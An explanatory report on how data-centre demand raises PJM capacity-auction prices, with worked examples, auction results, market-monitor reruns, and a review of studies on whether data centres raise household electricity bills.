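The decision did not rule out cutting power to data centres in return for an earlier connection. The interim service that FERC ordered PJM to offer data centres beside power plants also involves cuts before an emergency. Customers choose this service, whereas PJM's broader plan would have imposed the cuts. They pay the normal transmission rate but no charge for generating capacity, according to National Law Review.

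Compulsory cuts for other data centres are now largely up to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Texas could act alone because ERCOT's grid lies almost entirely within the state. PJM's 13 states and the District of Columbia share one pool of power plants, so cuts required by one state also protect customers in the others. Developers can also move to a state that doesn't require cuts.

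## How data-centre demand enters capacity prices in the PJM auctions

The states in PJM's region share the output and cost of a common pool of power plants. Customers pay part of that cost through PJM's capacity auction. Data centres affect the auction price through the demand forecast, often years before they use any electricity.

### From a forecast to a price

Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, set out how the auction works:

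1. **Forecast the peak.** PJM estimates the highest demand in the delivery year, which runs from June to May. The forecast includes data centres with firm commitments.
2. **Add a reserve.** PJM simulates 40,300 versions of the year, using 31 years of weather records, to find the reserve margin that meets its one-day-in-ten-years limit on outages. For 2028/29 the margin is 20%.
3. **Adjust for reliability.** PJM credits each type of plant only with the output it expects in the riskiest hours. An eight-hour battery, for example, got 70% of its capacity for 2027/28.
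4. **Draw a demand curve.** Customers don't bid, so PJM decides what it will pay for each amount of credited capacity. It pays the maximum price if supply is at or below 99% of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5%, and nothing at 106%. The maximum depends on the estimated cost of a new gas turbine, less three-quarters of its expected earnings from selling energy and grid services.
5. **Rank the offers.** Nearly all existing plants must take part. PJM ranks their offers from cheapest to most expensive and limits the offers of owners with market power.
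6. **Pay one price.** Every accepted plant gets the price at which the ranked offers meet the demand curve, even if its owner asked for less. An area with too few lines to import power can have a higher price.

Utilities and other suppliers pay for the capacity according to their customers' share of peak demand. For 2028/29, PJM's "pool requirement" is 0.9401 MW of credited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand. The figure is below 1, despite the 20% reserve, because the average plant gets credit for only about 78% of its capacity (1.20 × 0.783 ≈ 0.94). At the latest price of $325 per MW per day, 1,000 MW of peak demand therefore costs:

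1,000 × 0.9401 × $325 × 365 ≈ $112 million a year

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the same capacity would cost about $10 million. The $112 million comes to about $15 per MWh for a data centre with an 85% load factor, and $36 per MWh for homes with the same combined peak and a 35% load factor.

### Why a few gigawatts multiply the price

Suppose a region has 104 GW of credited capacity. Owners offer 70 GW at $0, 25 GW at $30 and 9 GW of old plants at $50 per MW-day. The demand curve has the same shape as PJM's, with a maximum price of $500, and nobody can build another plant in time.

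| Credited capacity required | Price per MW-day | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 96 GW | $50 | $1.8 billion |
| 99 GW | $53 | $2.0 billion |
| 101 GW | $168 | $6.4 billion |
| 103 GW | $303 | $11.5 billion |
| 105 GW | $495 | $18.8 billion |

The first 3 GW of growth barely changes the price, because the region still has old, previously unneeded plants. At 99 GW the auction has bought all the capacity on offer, and further growth pushes the price up the demand curve. Another 6 GW multiplies the price by nine, and every plant in the region receives the increase. If developers could quickly build new plants for $200 per MW-day, the price would stop rising near $200.

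PJM's surplus shrank in a similar way. In the auction for 2024/25, owners offered 8,530 MW that PJM didn't buy. In the auction for the following year, that amount fell to 1,020 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

### Results since 2024/25

| Delivery year | Main price per MW-day | Capacity bought at auction | Total | Reserve margin (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
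| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 147,479 MW | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 135,684 MW | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 134,205 MW | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 134,478 MW | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 138,318 MW | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

The latest total is 138,318 MW × $325 per MW-day × 365 days, or $16.41 billion. The same calculation for 2024/25 gives $1.6 billion, which is below that year's total because some areas paid more than the main price, including New Jersey at about $53 per MW-day. Megawatts fell after 2024/25 largely because new rules give plants less credit. Customers' costs differ from these totals because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

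The last three auction prices were all at a cap set by a settlement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. FERC accepted the settlement in April 2025 for two auctions and extended the limits a year later to two more. Power Magazine gives the current limits as a cap of $256.75 and a floor of $138.25 per megawatt of a plant's full capacity. PJM converts them to $325 and $175 per credited megawatt, using the credit for a standard gas turbine. The 2.5% fall in the latest price came from this conversion and doesn't mean the shortage has eased.

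### The July 2026 auction

PJM needed 156,013 MW of credited capacity for 2028/29 but secured 149,182 MW, including 10,864 MW that some utilities arrange outside the auction. The shortfall was 6,831 MW, or 4.4%. The whole region had fallen short only once before, by about 6,500 MW in the previous auction. PJM (2026) said the shortage would mean smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily outages.

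The requirement rose by 3,613 MW from the previous auction, but only about 1,300 MW of the increase came from higher forecast demand. The rest came from higher average credits for plants, which raised both the requirement and the supply. Supply offered at auction grew by 3,447 MW, mainly because of these higher credits and because owners held back less capacity. Only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades, down from 774 MW a year earlier.

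PJM also simulated the auction without the price limits. The price would have reached $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and the total cost would have been $29.7 billion. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for only 77 MW of additional capacity.

The simulation uses the offers that owners made under the cap, and PJM doesn't know how those offers would have changed without the cap. A developer who needed $400 per MW-day for a new plant had no reason to offer it in an auction that could pay at most $325. The simulation is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the cap saved customers on existing plants, but not of how much new supply a higher price would attract. The $554.72 also depends partly on PJM's own choices, because with supply below 99% of the requirement, the price would be at the top of the demand curve, which PJM sets from its estimate of the cost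 of a new plant.

### Rerunning the auctions without data centres

The best-known estimates of data centres' effect on capacity prices come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. It reruns each auction with the same offers and rules but removes data centres from the demand forecast. This lowers the capacity requirement and shifts the demand curve, which results in a lower price. The monitor attributes the difference in total cost between the actual auction and the rerun to data centres.

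Lahvis and colleagues report the percentage effects for three auctions. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, gave Utility Dive the figures for the latest auction and for all four together. Converted to dollars, the results are:

| Delivery year | Actual total | Total without data centres | Attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
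| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $8.8 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $34.2 billion | $29.4 billion (46%) |

In the 2026/27 auction, data centres raised the total cost of capacity by 82% but increased the amount bought by only 0.7%. Almost all the extra money therefore went on higher prices for plants that PJM would have bought anyway.

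The price cap and floor reduce the measured effect of data centres, so their falling share of the total doesn't mean that their influence is fading. The cap limits the actual price, and the floor limits how far the price can fall in the rerun. Without these limits, data centres would have raised the 2027/28 total by 283% instead of 65.5%, and their share would have been about 74%.

The monitor attributed about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to data centres that did not yet exist, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. As with any joint effect, the split between existing and future data centres can depend on which load the analyst removes first.

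The reruns also assume that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centres. Over several years, lower prices would probably have led some owners to close plants, raising prices again. The estimates are therefore more reliable for these four auctions than for the long-run cost of data centres. They also support the monitor's policy position, which is that new data centres should bring their own generation. The monitor said this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, according to the American Public Power Association.

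### Other causes, and why the shares can exceed 100%

The monitor had earlier identified other reasons for the jump in 2025/26, including the new way of crediting plants that PJM adopted after many gas plants failed during a winter storm in December 2022. A rerun under the old rules showed that the new ones had raised the total by 49.1%, or about $4.8 billion.

In its reply, PJM (2024) accepted the size of the effect but attributed nearly all of it to better modelling of winter risks, which it considered necessary. It also said the changes accounted for less than a fifth of the fall in surplus capacity between the two auctions. A small part of that fall was thus enough to cause a third of the final bill, as in the example, where the price climbs steeply once the surplus is gone.

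The monitor also objected that PJM had left out plants it was paying to postpone retirement, and that it rated gas plants by their summer output although they can produce more in cold weather. When the monitor reran the auction with various rule changes, the total bill fell from $14.7 billion to between $6.7 billion and $12.0 billion. The lowest total represents a saving of $8.0 billion with data-centre demand unchanged. That saving and the $9.3 billion attributed to data centres add up to $17.3 billion, which is more than the actual bill, so the two amounts overlap.

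This is not an arithmetical error. In the example above, suppose the region starts with a requirement of 96 GW. Data centres then add 3 GW to it, and 3 GW of old plants retire:

| Change | Price per MW-day |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| Data centres only | $53 |
| Retirements only | $50 |
| Both | $221 |

Removing the data centres brings the price back to $50, and removing the retirements brings it back to $53, so the first appears to have caused the whole increase and the second nearly all of it. Both calculations are correct, but each removes one factor while keeping the other, so adding the results counts most of the increase twice.

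In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm E3 give a lower estimate for data centres. They attribute about half of the price increase between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growth in demand, mostly from data centres, and the rest to rule changes, retirements and other causes. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The result doesn't directly contradict the monitor's 64%, because E3 explains the change between two auctions, while the monitor compares one auction with a hypothetical version of the same auction.

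Slow connection of new generators increases the effect of every other cause, because new plants could otherwise have replaced the lost surplus. PJM blamed the first shortfall, for 2027/28, on both a surge in data-centre load and supply-chain delays.

The argument that data centres raise capacity prices is stronger for the years ahead. PJM expects them to account for about 30 of the 32 GW of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Without them, peak demand would barely grow, and ordinary power-plant retirements and delays to new plants would be much easier to manage.

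### Do forecasts drive the price?

PJM can't fully correct a forecast that proves too high. It holds smaller auctions before the delivery year to adjust the amount of capacity, but these don't change the price of capacity it has already bought. If the data centres in the forecast never open, customers may still have paid for capacity to serve them. This risk is the reason for the request, reported by Howland, to delay the December auction.

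Some critics blame PJM more than data centres. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, an article from the research company SemiAnalysis, argue that the auction's design and PJM's modelling are the main reasons for higher bills. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to set its reserve, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own grid model to clients, so it has a commercial interest in showing that PJM's is poor.

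The $12 billion probably overlaps with the monitor's estimate, because an error that adds a few gigawatts to the requirement costs billions only when the surplus is small, and data centres helped use up the surplus. So even if the $12 billion is right, it doesn't show that data centres had little effect.

Texas, unlike PJM, has no capacity market. Its power plants earn most of their money by selling energy, at prices that can rise very high when supply is short. A data centre that exists only in a forecast can raise the price of contracts for future years but has little effect on the price of energy today. ERCOT's demand forecasts for 2031 are far above its record peak, but no auction charges customers for the difference in advance.

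A study by the consulting firm Bates White, cited by Beer and colleagues, found that Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in demand and the smallest increases in rates. Virginia is in PJM, which has a capacity market, so its inclusion weakens the finding as an argument against capacity markets. Texas has also added far more solar power than most states, which could have held down prices with or without a capacity market. Because Texas has no capacity market to commit plants years ahead to meet the forecast peak, its customers bear more of the risk of price spikes when supply runs short.

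### Capacity prices and energy prices

Capacity is the fastest-growing part of wholesale costs in PJM, but energy is a much larger part. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) compares the average cost per MWh in the first seven months of 2025 and 2026:

| Part of the wholesale cost | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | $23.96 |
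| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | $11.23 |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | $1.14 |
| Other | $1.71 | $2.34 | $0.63 |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | $36.96 |

Energy accounts for 65% of the increase and capacity for 30%. Capacity costs rose so steeply partly because the old price of $28.92 still applied until the end of May 2025.

Weather caused much of the increase in energy costs. The average energy cost reached $155 per MWh in January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern hit, then fell to between $40 and $51 from March to June. It rose to $87 in July, during hot weather.

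Energy prices also depend on how PJM handles overloaded lines. When a line reaches its limit and no available plant can relieve it, PJM's pricing software can apply a penalty, normally $2,000 per MWh, which raises prices in the area beyond the line. These penalties account for 45% of the increase in real-time energy prices between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while fuel and other consumables account for 35%. PJM often triggers the penalties by lowering a line's limit in its software, typically by 5%. The monitor considers about 94% of such cases incorrect, so some of the increase may come from PJM's operating practices more than from a physical shortage.

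Total electricity use in the region rose by only 1.8% over the same seven months, so data-centre growth is unlikely to explain most of the 46.5% increase in energy costs. It could still raise costs locally. Power lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" were overloaded for several hours on 26 May. From January to July, real-time energy prices averaged about $100 per MWh in Dominion's area and $38 around Chicago. The winter storm and other limits on the grid also contributed to the gap.

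The monitor estimates that without data centres' effect on capacity prices, wholesale power would have cost $106.05 per MWh instead of $116.53. The $10.48 difference, 9% of the total cost, excludes any effect on energy and transmission costs, which Bowring says data centres have also raised. How much of these wholesale costs reaches household bills depends on suppliers' contracts and regulators' decisions.

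### Why high prices have attracted so little new supply

The 525 MW of new plants and upgrades in the July 2026 auction will earn about $62 million in the delivery year, or 0.4% of the $16.4 billion total. Nearly all the rest will go to existing plants and to customers who agree to cut their demand. Paying existing plants can improve reliability by keeping old ones open. By the monitor's figures, the owner of a typical combined-cycle gas plant could have saved about $149 per MW-day in 2025 by closing it. A capacity price of $269.92 per MW-day covers that cost, but at $28.92 per MW-day the plant would need profits from selling energy to cover the rest.

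New plants need more time than the recent auctions have allowed. PJM normally holds its main auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the latest one only 23 months before. A new combined-cycle plant can take five years or more. One study that Lahvis and colleagues cite found that gas projects in PJM waited an average of 7.4 years between applying for a connection and getting an agreement. When developers asked for more time for generation projects between 2023 and 2025, they cited state or local permits for 29% of the projects and supply chains for 23%.

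Even at the cap, the capacity price is low compared with today's construction costs. A recent estimate puts the cost of building a gas plant at $3,000 per kW. At the capped price, the plant would earn about $94 per kW a year from the auction, or 3% of its construction cost. It would also earn money from selling energy, but investors need confidence that the combined income will last for decades, and the auction guarantees a capacity price for only one year.

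PJM's consultants at the Brattle Group estimated that an investor who expected high prices to be temporary would need between $633 and $3,040 per MW-day in the 2028/29 auction. That range is far above the cap and also above the $554.72 in PJM's simulation for most of the region.

Investors also have to guess what politicians and regulators will do. If governments respond to high prices by imposing a cap, developers may doubt that prices will ever rise enough to justify a new plant. They then build less, the shortage continues, and prices stay at the cap. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy called this "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, blame the price spikes on PJM's dependence on short-term prices rather than on competition itself.

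Removing the cap would probably bring few new plants before 2028, because permits, turbines and connections take too long at any price. It could matter more for plants that would open after 2030, if investors believed the higher prices would last. Developers do want to build. In the first round of PJM's reformed connection process, they applied to connect 811 projects with a combined capacity of about 220 GW, though many of these may never go ahead.

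Because PJM pays every plant the same capacity price, raising that price to attract new plants is expensive. An extra $100 per MW-day for the 138,318 MW bought in the latest auction would cost about $5 billion a year, mostly for existing plants. Paying each owner only what it asked for might save little, because owners would have a reason to ask for close to the expected market price. Long-term contracts for new plants, like those in PJM's planned emergency purchase, avoid raising the price paid to existing ones.

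## Testing whether data centres raise household electricity bills

Capacity is only one part of a household's bill, and a large new customer also helps to pay for the other parts, so a higher capacity price doesn't determine what the household pays. If a data centre joins a system with spare capacity, it shares the utility's fixed costs and the average price falls. The average price rises if the utility has to build plants and lines for the data centre that cost more per megawatt-hour than the existing system.

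### Fixed costs and new costs at one utility

Suppose a utility has to recover fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, which makes $100 per MWh. A data centre then asks for another 2 TWh a year. Leaving fuel aside, the result depends on what the utility has to build:

| Case | Cost per year | Sales | Average per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | $100 |
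| No new investment | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | $83 |
| New plants and lines at $400 million a year | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | $117 |
| The same investment, but only a quarter of the demand arrives | $1.4 billion | 10.5 TWh | $133 |

The break-even point is $200 million a year of new costs, which is what 2 TWh brings in at the old average of $100.

Large customers usually pay less per megawatt-hour than households do, however, so households don't pay the average price. If the data centre pays $60 per megawatt-hour, it contributes $120 million a year. The other customers then pay an average of $88 if the utility builds nothing and $128 if it spends the $400 million. The data centre's lower price reduces the other customers' savings if the utility builds nothing and adds to their extra costs if it builds.

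When demand pushes up the wholesale price of power, utilities that buy on the market also pay more for everything they buy, even if nobody builds a new plant. An increase of $5 per MWh on 10 TWh of annual purchases costs existing customers $50 million a year. Most of the extra money paid in PJM's capacity auctions came from this effect.

### What Berkeley Lab found in 48 states

The best-known evidence that growth in demand lowers prices comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compares the 48 contiguous states. It measures how each state's average retail price across all types of customer, adjusted for inflation, changed between 2019 and 2024. It then uses regression, which separates the influence of several factors, to relate these changes to growth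 in electricity sales and seven other variables.

States where demand grew more tended to have smaller price increases, or price cuts. Each additional 10% of load was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh ($6 per MWh) lower. The relationship pointed the same way in four earlier, overlapping five-year periods, but was statistically significant in only two of them.

Over the five years to 2024 the national average price rose by 23%, about as much as inflation. After adjusting for inflation, prices fell in 31 states and rose in 17. Wiser and colleagues trace the increases mainly to causes other than growing demand:

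- **Wildfires and storms.** California's average price rose by 6.2 cents per kWh, more than twice as much as any other state's. Wildfire costs grew from 1.7% of its large private utilities' revenue requirements in 2019 to 17% by mid-2024. In Maine, the largest utility's storm surcharge went from about 0.1 to 1.8 cents per kWh in four years.
- **Rooftop solar.** Where its share of electricity sales grew by five percentage points, prices rose by about 1.1 cents. Owners of panels buy less from the utility, which then has to recover its fixed costs from fewer kilowatt-hours.
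- **Renewable energy requirements.** State rules that required more wind and solar power than the market would have supplied added about 0.4 cents. Wind and solar farms built without such rules had no clear effect on prices.
- **Natural gas.** After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, higher gas prices added about 0.9 cents between 2021 and 2023 in the ten most exposed states.

Utilities also spent heavily on replacing old poles, wires and substations. They would have had to do much of this work even without new customers, so extra sales helped pay for it.

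The study is weaker evidence about households than about customers as a whole. When Wiser and colleagues looked at residential prices alone, the effect of load growth was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to businesses accounting for most of the growth and to regulators dividing costs in ways that tended to favour large customers. The study also measured growth in total demand, and data centres were only part of that total.

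Cause and effect could also partly run the other way, because developers prefer to build where power is cheap. The researchers argue that demand responds little to prices within five years. That is reasonable for existing customers, but less convincing for a developer choosing between states.

### Why results up to 2024 can't settle the question

Most of the growth that Wiser and colleagues studied took place while power plants and lines had spare capacity. PJM's surplus almost disappeared in the auction for 2025/26, and the higher capacity price applied only from June 2025, after the study's data end. Wiser and colleagues cite PJM's auctions to show that a jump in demand can raise retail prices in the short term. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, reports that average prices rose faster than inflation in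 2025 for a range of regional reasons, not just load growth.

Comparing states has another weakness, which more recent data would not fix. PJM's capacity auction usually sets the same price for most of its region, so a data centre in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey as much as in Virginia. Comparing the two states would then show no difference, which could be mistaken for the data centre having no effect. State comparisons are therefore poor at detecting the increase that PJM's market monitor measured.

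### A test based on highways planned in 1947

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to account for developers' preference for states with cheap electricity. It uses the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state, because this should influence where data centres are built but have no other connection with electricity prices. Fibre-optic cables often follow these highways, and data centres are built near the cables. The paper adjusts for population, economic output and region, then compares residential prices with the data-centre capacity that the highway plan would predict. Two of the three authors work at EPRI.

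The paper concludes that each doubling of data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a range of 1.4% to 12.1%. The estimated effect was half as large for 2019 to 2024. The model uses a logarithmic scale, on which the 3.5% estimate implies a fall of about 2.4% for an exact doubling.

This result points in the same direction as Berkeley Lab's, but its size depends heavily on using the highway plan to predict data-centre capacity. When the researchers instead followed each state over time, the estimated effect was less than a tenth as large. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of capacity over the full period, although the researchers used statistical tests designed for that problem. Because the plan never changes, they could not remove permanent differences between states. States with long highways tend to be large, and size may affect the cost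 of electricity in other ways. Their check for effects on neighbouring states, which matters most for a shared market like PJM, used too weak a predictor to be informative.

Watten and colleagues expect prices to fall when utilities can build freely and serving extra demand costs less than the current average. They think these conditions held nearly everywhere in the past, partly because new plants were becoming cheaper than old ones. Shortages of turbines and transformers, along with tariffs on solar panels, now make the conditions less likely to hold, and the researchers warn that such constraints could reverse their result. At builders' recent quotes, the cost of power from a new gas plant is already well above the running cost of most existing plants.

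### Studies that find higher prices

Several studies from 2026 find that data centres raised prices, including in the years when Watten and colleagues find a fall. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) links the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to individual utilities' prices and investments. It finds that average prices rose by 2.7% and residential prices by 2.1%. At investor-owned utilities, average prices rose by 5.6%.

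This study offers the clearest evidence that both mechanisms operate. After data centres arrived, utilities invested more, and regulators let them earn a return on a larger stock of equipment. Prices rose less where utilities made fuller use of their systems. Studying individual utilities also suits the question better than using state averages, because a utility recovers the cost of a local substation from its own customers, and a statewide average dilutes the effect.

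Counties are a less reliable unit because one utility often serves several. Georgia Tech researchers Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng compared counties before and after a data centre opened. Where the utility served few neighbouring counties, which makes a local effect easier to see, prices rose by about 5% overall and 3.6% for households.

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) also found higher electricity prices in counties where data centres grew between 1995 and 2020. Because developers choose where to build, they predicted each county's data-centre growth from its distance to fibre-optic routes, its college population in 1980, and the growth of data centres abroad. But when they compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect almost disappeared. The original result may therefore reflect differences between states that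 have little to do with data centres.

The size of Alvarez and colleagues' estimate is also hard to interpret. They describe their figures as approximate percentages, but that would mean the average county's price rose by only 3.8% in 25 years. A rise of 3.8 cents per kWh would make more sense.

The most recent estimate of the effect on household prices is small. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, November 2026) reports on a working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. The working paper estimates that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40 per MWh at the utilities it studied. At that rate, a home using 700 kWh a month would pay about $1.20 more a month. The *Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity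 Prices* (2026), described this as "only a small effect" on residential prices.

The larger industrial increase is some evidence against the view that households always carry most of the burden. Industrial prices may have risen more because they follow the wholesale market more closely, while household prices change only when a regulator approves a change or a supply contract ends. If so, households may not yet have felt the full effect.

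*Don't Blame the Data Centers* estimates that wholesale electricity prices rise by an average of $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data centre arrives in a pricing zone, because grid operators have to run more expensive plants. New plants take more than a year to build, so this figure reflects the immediate effect and may overstate the lasting one.

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centres had larger effects in some places, raising wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reported that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

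### Projections for the next few years

Studies of past prices cover a period with far fewer data centres than developers now plan. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled Texas with all 371 data-centre projects on their list, a combined 38.9 GW, running by 2030. The model adds the cheapest combination of power plants and lines, calculates wholesale prices from May to October, and divides the transmission costs among customers.

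With 2023 weather, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $11.50 a month for a home that uses 700 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. Allowing developers to build gas plants beside the data centres lowers the increase to 0.92 cents per kWh, or about $6.40 a month.

The Texas result is sensitive to its assumptions. Using the weather of other years gives 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Applying ERCOT's own rule for pricing scarce reserves lowers the wholesale part from 1.12 cents to 0.81 for 2023, but gives 2.34 to 2.89 cents for the four earlier years. If cancellations left only a quarter of the planned capacity, the wholesale increase would still be 60% as large. The model covers only the season of highest demand, so its results can't simply be extended to a whole year.

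Official bodies also expect upward pressure on prices. Zhou and colleagues report an EIA projection that data centres could raise wholesale prices in ERCOT by nearly 80% by 2027 in a high-demand scenario. Climate Power, which campaigns for renewable energy, cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *Trump’s Clean Energy Cuts Will “Nearly Double” Data Center Rate Hikes*. The bank's researchers expect that the build-out of data centres could add up to one percentage point to consumer price inflation by 2030 through higher electricity prices. Slow growth in wind and solar power could nearly double this effect.

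Virginia's legislative auditors warned in 2024 that data centres could push up residential bills if the state did not change how it sets prices. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) points out that the warning was a forecast about much larger loads, not evidence that households near data centres had already seen large increases.

### One New Jersey household's bill

In New Jersey, for example, PJM's capacity auction price reaches households through their electricity suppliers. The state's utilities don't generate power for their customers. Households either choose a competing supplier or stay with their utility, which buys power for them through an annual state auction. Either way, the supplier has to pay PJM's capacity price, and Lahvis and colleagues describe the state's customers as "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's markets.

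PJM held its auction for 2025/26 in July 2024. New Jersey completed its supply auction in February 2025, and the new prices appeared on bills that June, 11 months after PJM's auction. The price from PJM's July 2026 auction will take 23 months to reach bills.

Suppose a household uses 700 kWh a month and paid 20 cents per kWh before June 2025, or $140 a month. At the latest auction price, capacity costs homes with a 35% load factor about $36 per MWh. Applying the same calculation to each year's price gives:

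| Year from June | Auction price per MW-day | Capacity cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $53 | $4 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $21 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $26 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $26 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $25 |

The first row is approximate because PJM credited power plants differently then. Capacity costs rise from about 3% of the bill to 13%, and add $17 a month in June 2025.

Average bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025, according to Lahvis and colleagues. For this household, that would be an increase of $24 to $28 a month, with 60–70% of it from capacity and the rest from energy, networks and other charges. PJM's market monitor attributes 64% of auction costs to data centres. Applying that share to the $21 gives about $13.50 a month, or 8% of the new bill.

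That is more than ten times the $1.20 from the Harvard and Pennsylvania study, but the two figures measure different things. The $1.20 is an average for utilities in several parts of the country, mostly from before capacity prices jumped. The $13.50 applies to a state without its own regulated power plants, and includes the effect of all data centres in PJM's region, even those that were only forecast. The $13.50 also depends on suppliers passing on the auction price in full and immediately, which those with long-term contracts or their own plants may not do.

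### Where bills are likely to fall or rise

The IEA concludes in its 2026 report that data centres don't necessarily raise prices. It expects new demand to lower prices in systems with excess supply and to raise them where supply is tight. By this reasoning, PJM is the most likely place for an increase, since its last two auctions fell short of their targets. The central United States and New England had enough supply in mid-2026, but New England has little growth in large loads that could share its costs.

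California has a power surplus and very high fixed costs, so extra sales could lower bills considerably. The utility PG&E argues that sales to data centres will do so. But the Cornell estimate for the southern Bay Area suggests that a statewide surplus doesn't help much if the lines into a city are full.

Location matters even more in the Texas model. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 GW of load at Houston or Austin leaves at most 140 GWh of demand unserved from May to October. The same load at Childress, in the north of the state, leaves 18,700 GWh unserved.

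How demand varies over time also affects the result. The IEA compares a steady load to reliable passenger numbers, which let an airline fill its planes and sell cheaper tickets. A data centre with a load factor of 85% uses power plants and lines well, but it also adds to demand when they are already at full capacity. If it can cut its demand then, the utility may avoid most of the $400 million a year in the example, while still selling nearly 2 TWh more.

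A utility that relies on data centres' requests can easily build too much or too early. The last row of the first table shows the cost of that mistake. Dominion's past forecasts have been fairly accurate, which lowers the risk of unused equipment in Virginia but doesn't add supply.

The prices charged to large customers can override all these conditions. If the data centre in the example pays the full $400 million a year for its new plants and lines, other customers still pay $100 per MWh, and if it also contributes to the old costs, their price falls. Bills in Louisiana depend heavily on what the large customer pays, because Entergy plans ten gas plants for Meta alone. Entergy's other customers are protected only if Meta keeps paying for the plants until they are paid off, even if it uses less power than planned.

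## Dividing the costs between data centres and other customers

A utility has to order lines, substations and sometimes power plants for a data centre years before it knows how much electricity the data centre will use. Suppose it builds for 1,000 MW and the data centre uses only 400 MW. The equipment costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is in use, so the data centre, other customers or the utility's shareholders have to pay for the unused part. US regulators usually let a utility recover spending that was reasonable when it made the decision, so shareholders rarely bear much of the loss.

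### A $1 billion investment for demand that may not come

Suppose the equipment costs $1 billion, and the utility recovers this over 30 years in equal annual instalments, like those of a mortgage, with a return of 8% a year on the unpaid balance. Each instalment is about $89 million, or $89,000 for each of the 1,000 MW.

| Case | Data centre pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
|---|---|---|
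| All 1,000 MW arrives | $89 million | $0 |
| 400 MW arrives, and the customer pays only for what it uses | $36 million | $53 million |
| 400 MW arrives, with a minimum payment for 60% of the reserved capacity | $53 million | $36 million |
| 400 MW arrives, with a minimum payment for 85% | $76 million | $13 million |

If the other customers use 10 TWh a year, a $53 million gap adds $5.30 to each megawatt-hour. A home that uses 700 kWh a month would pay about $3.70 more a month for equipment it doesn't need.

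The loss is smaller if the utility can find another customer for the spare capacity. Dominion has a long list of requests, so it could probably find one, at least where the equipment is in the right place. Entergy would find it much harder to replace Meta's 5 GW campus in Louisiana.

### How large-load tariffs reduce the risk

Many US utilities now have large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very large customers. The main protection is usually a minimum monthly payment, under which the customer pays for a set share of its reserved capacity even if it uses less. A high minimum also gives developers a reason to request only the capacity they expect to need.

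The length of the contract determines how long that protection lasts. In the example, about $830 million of the original $1 billion is still unpaid after 12 years, because most of the early instalments go towards the return. US utilities more often write off an equal part of the cost each year. This makes bills higher at first but leaves $600 million unpaid after 12 years. Either way, other customers take over most of the cost if the data centre closes when its contract ends and nobody replaces it.

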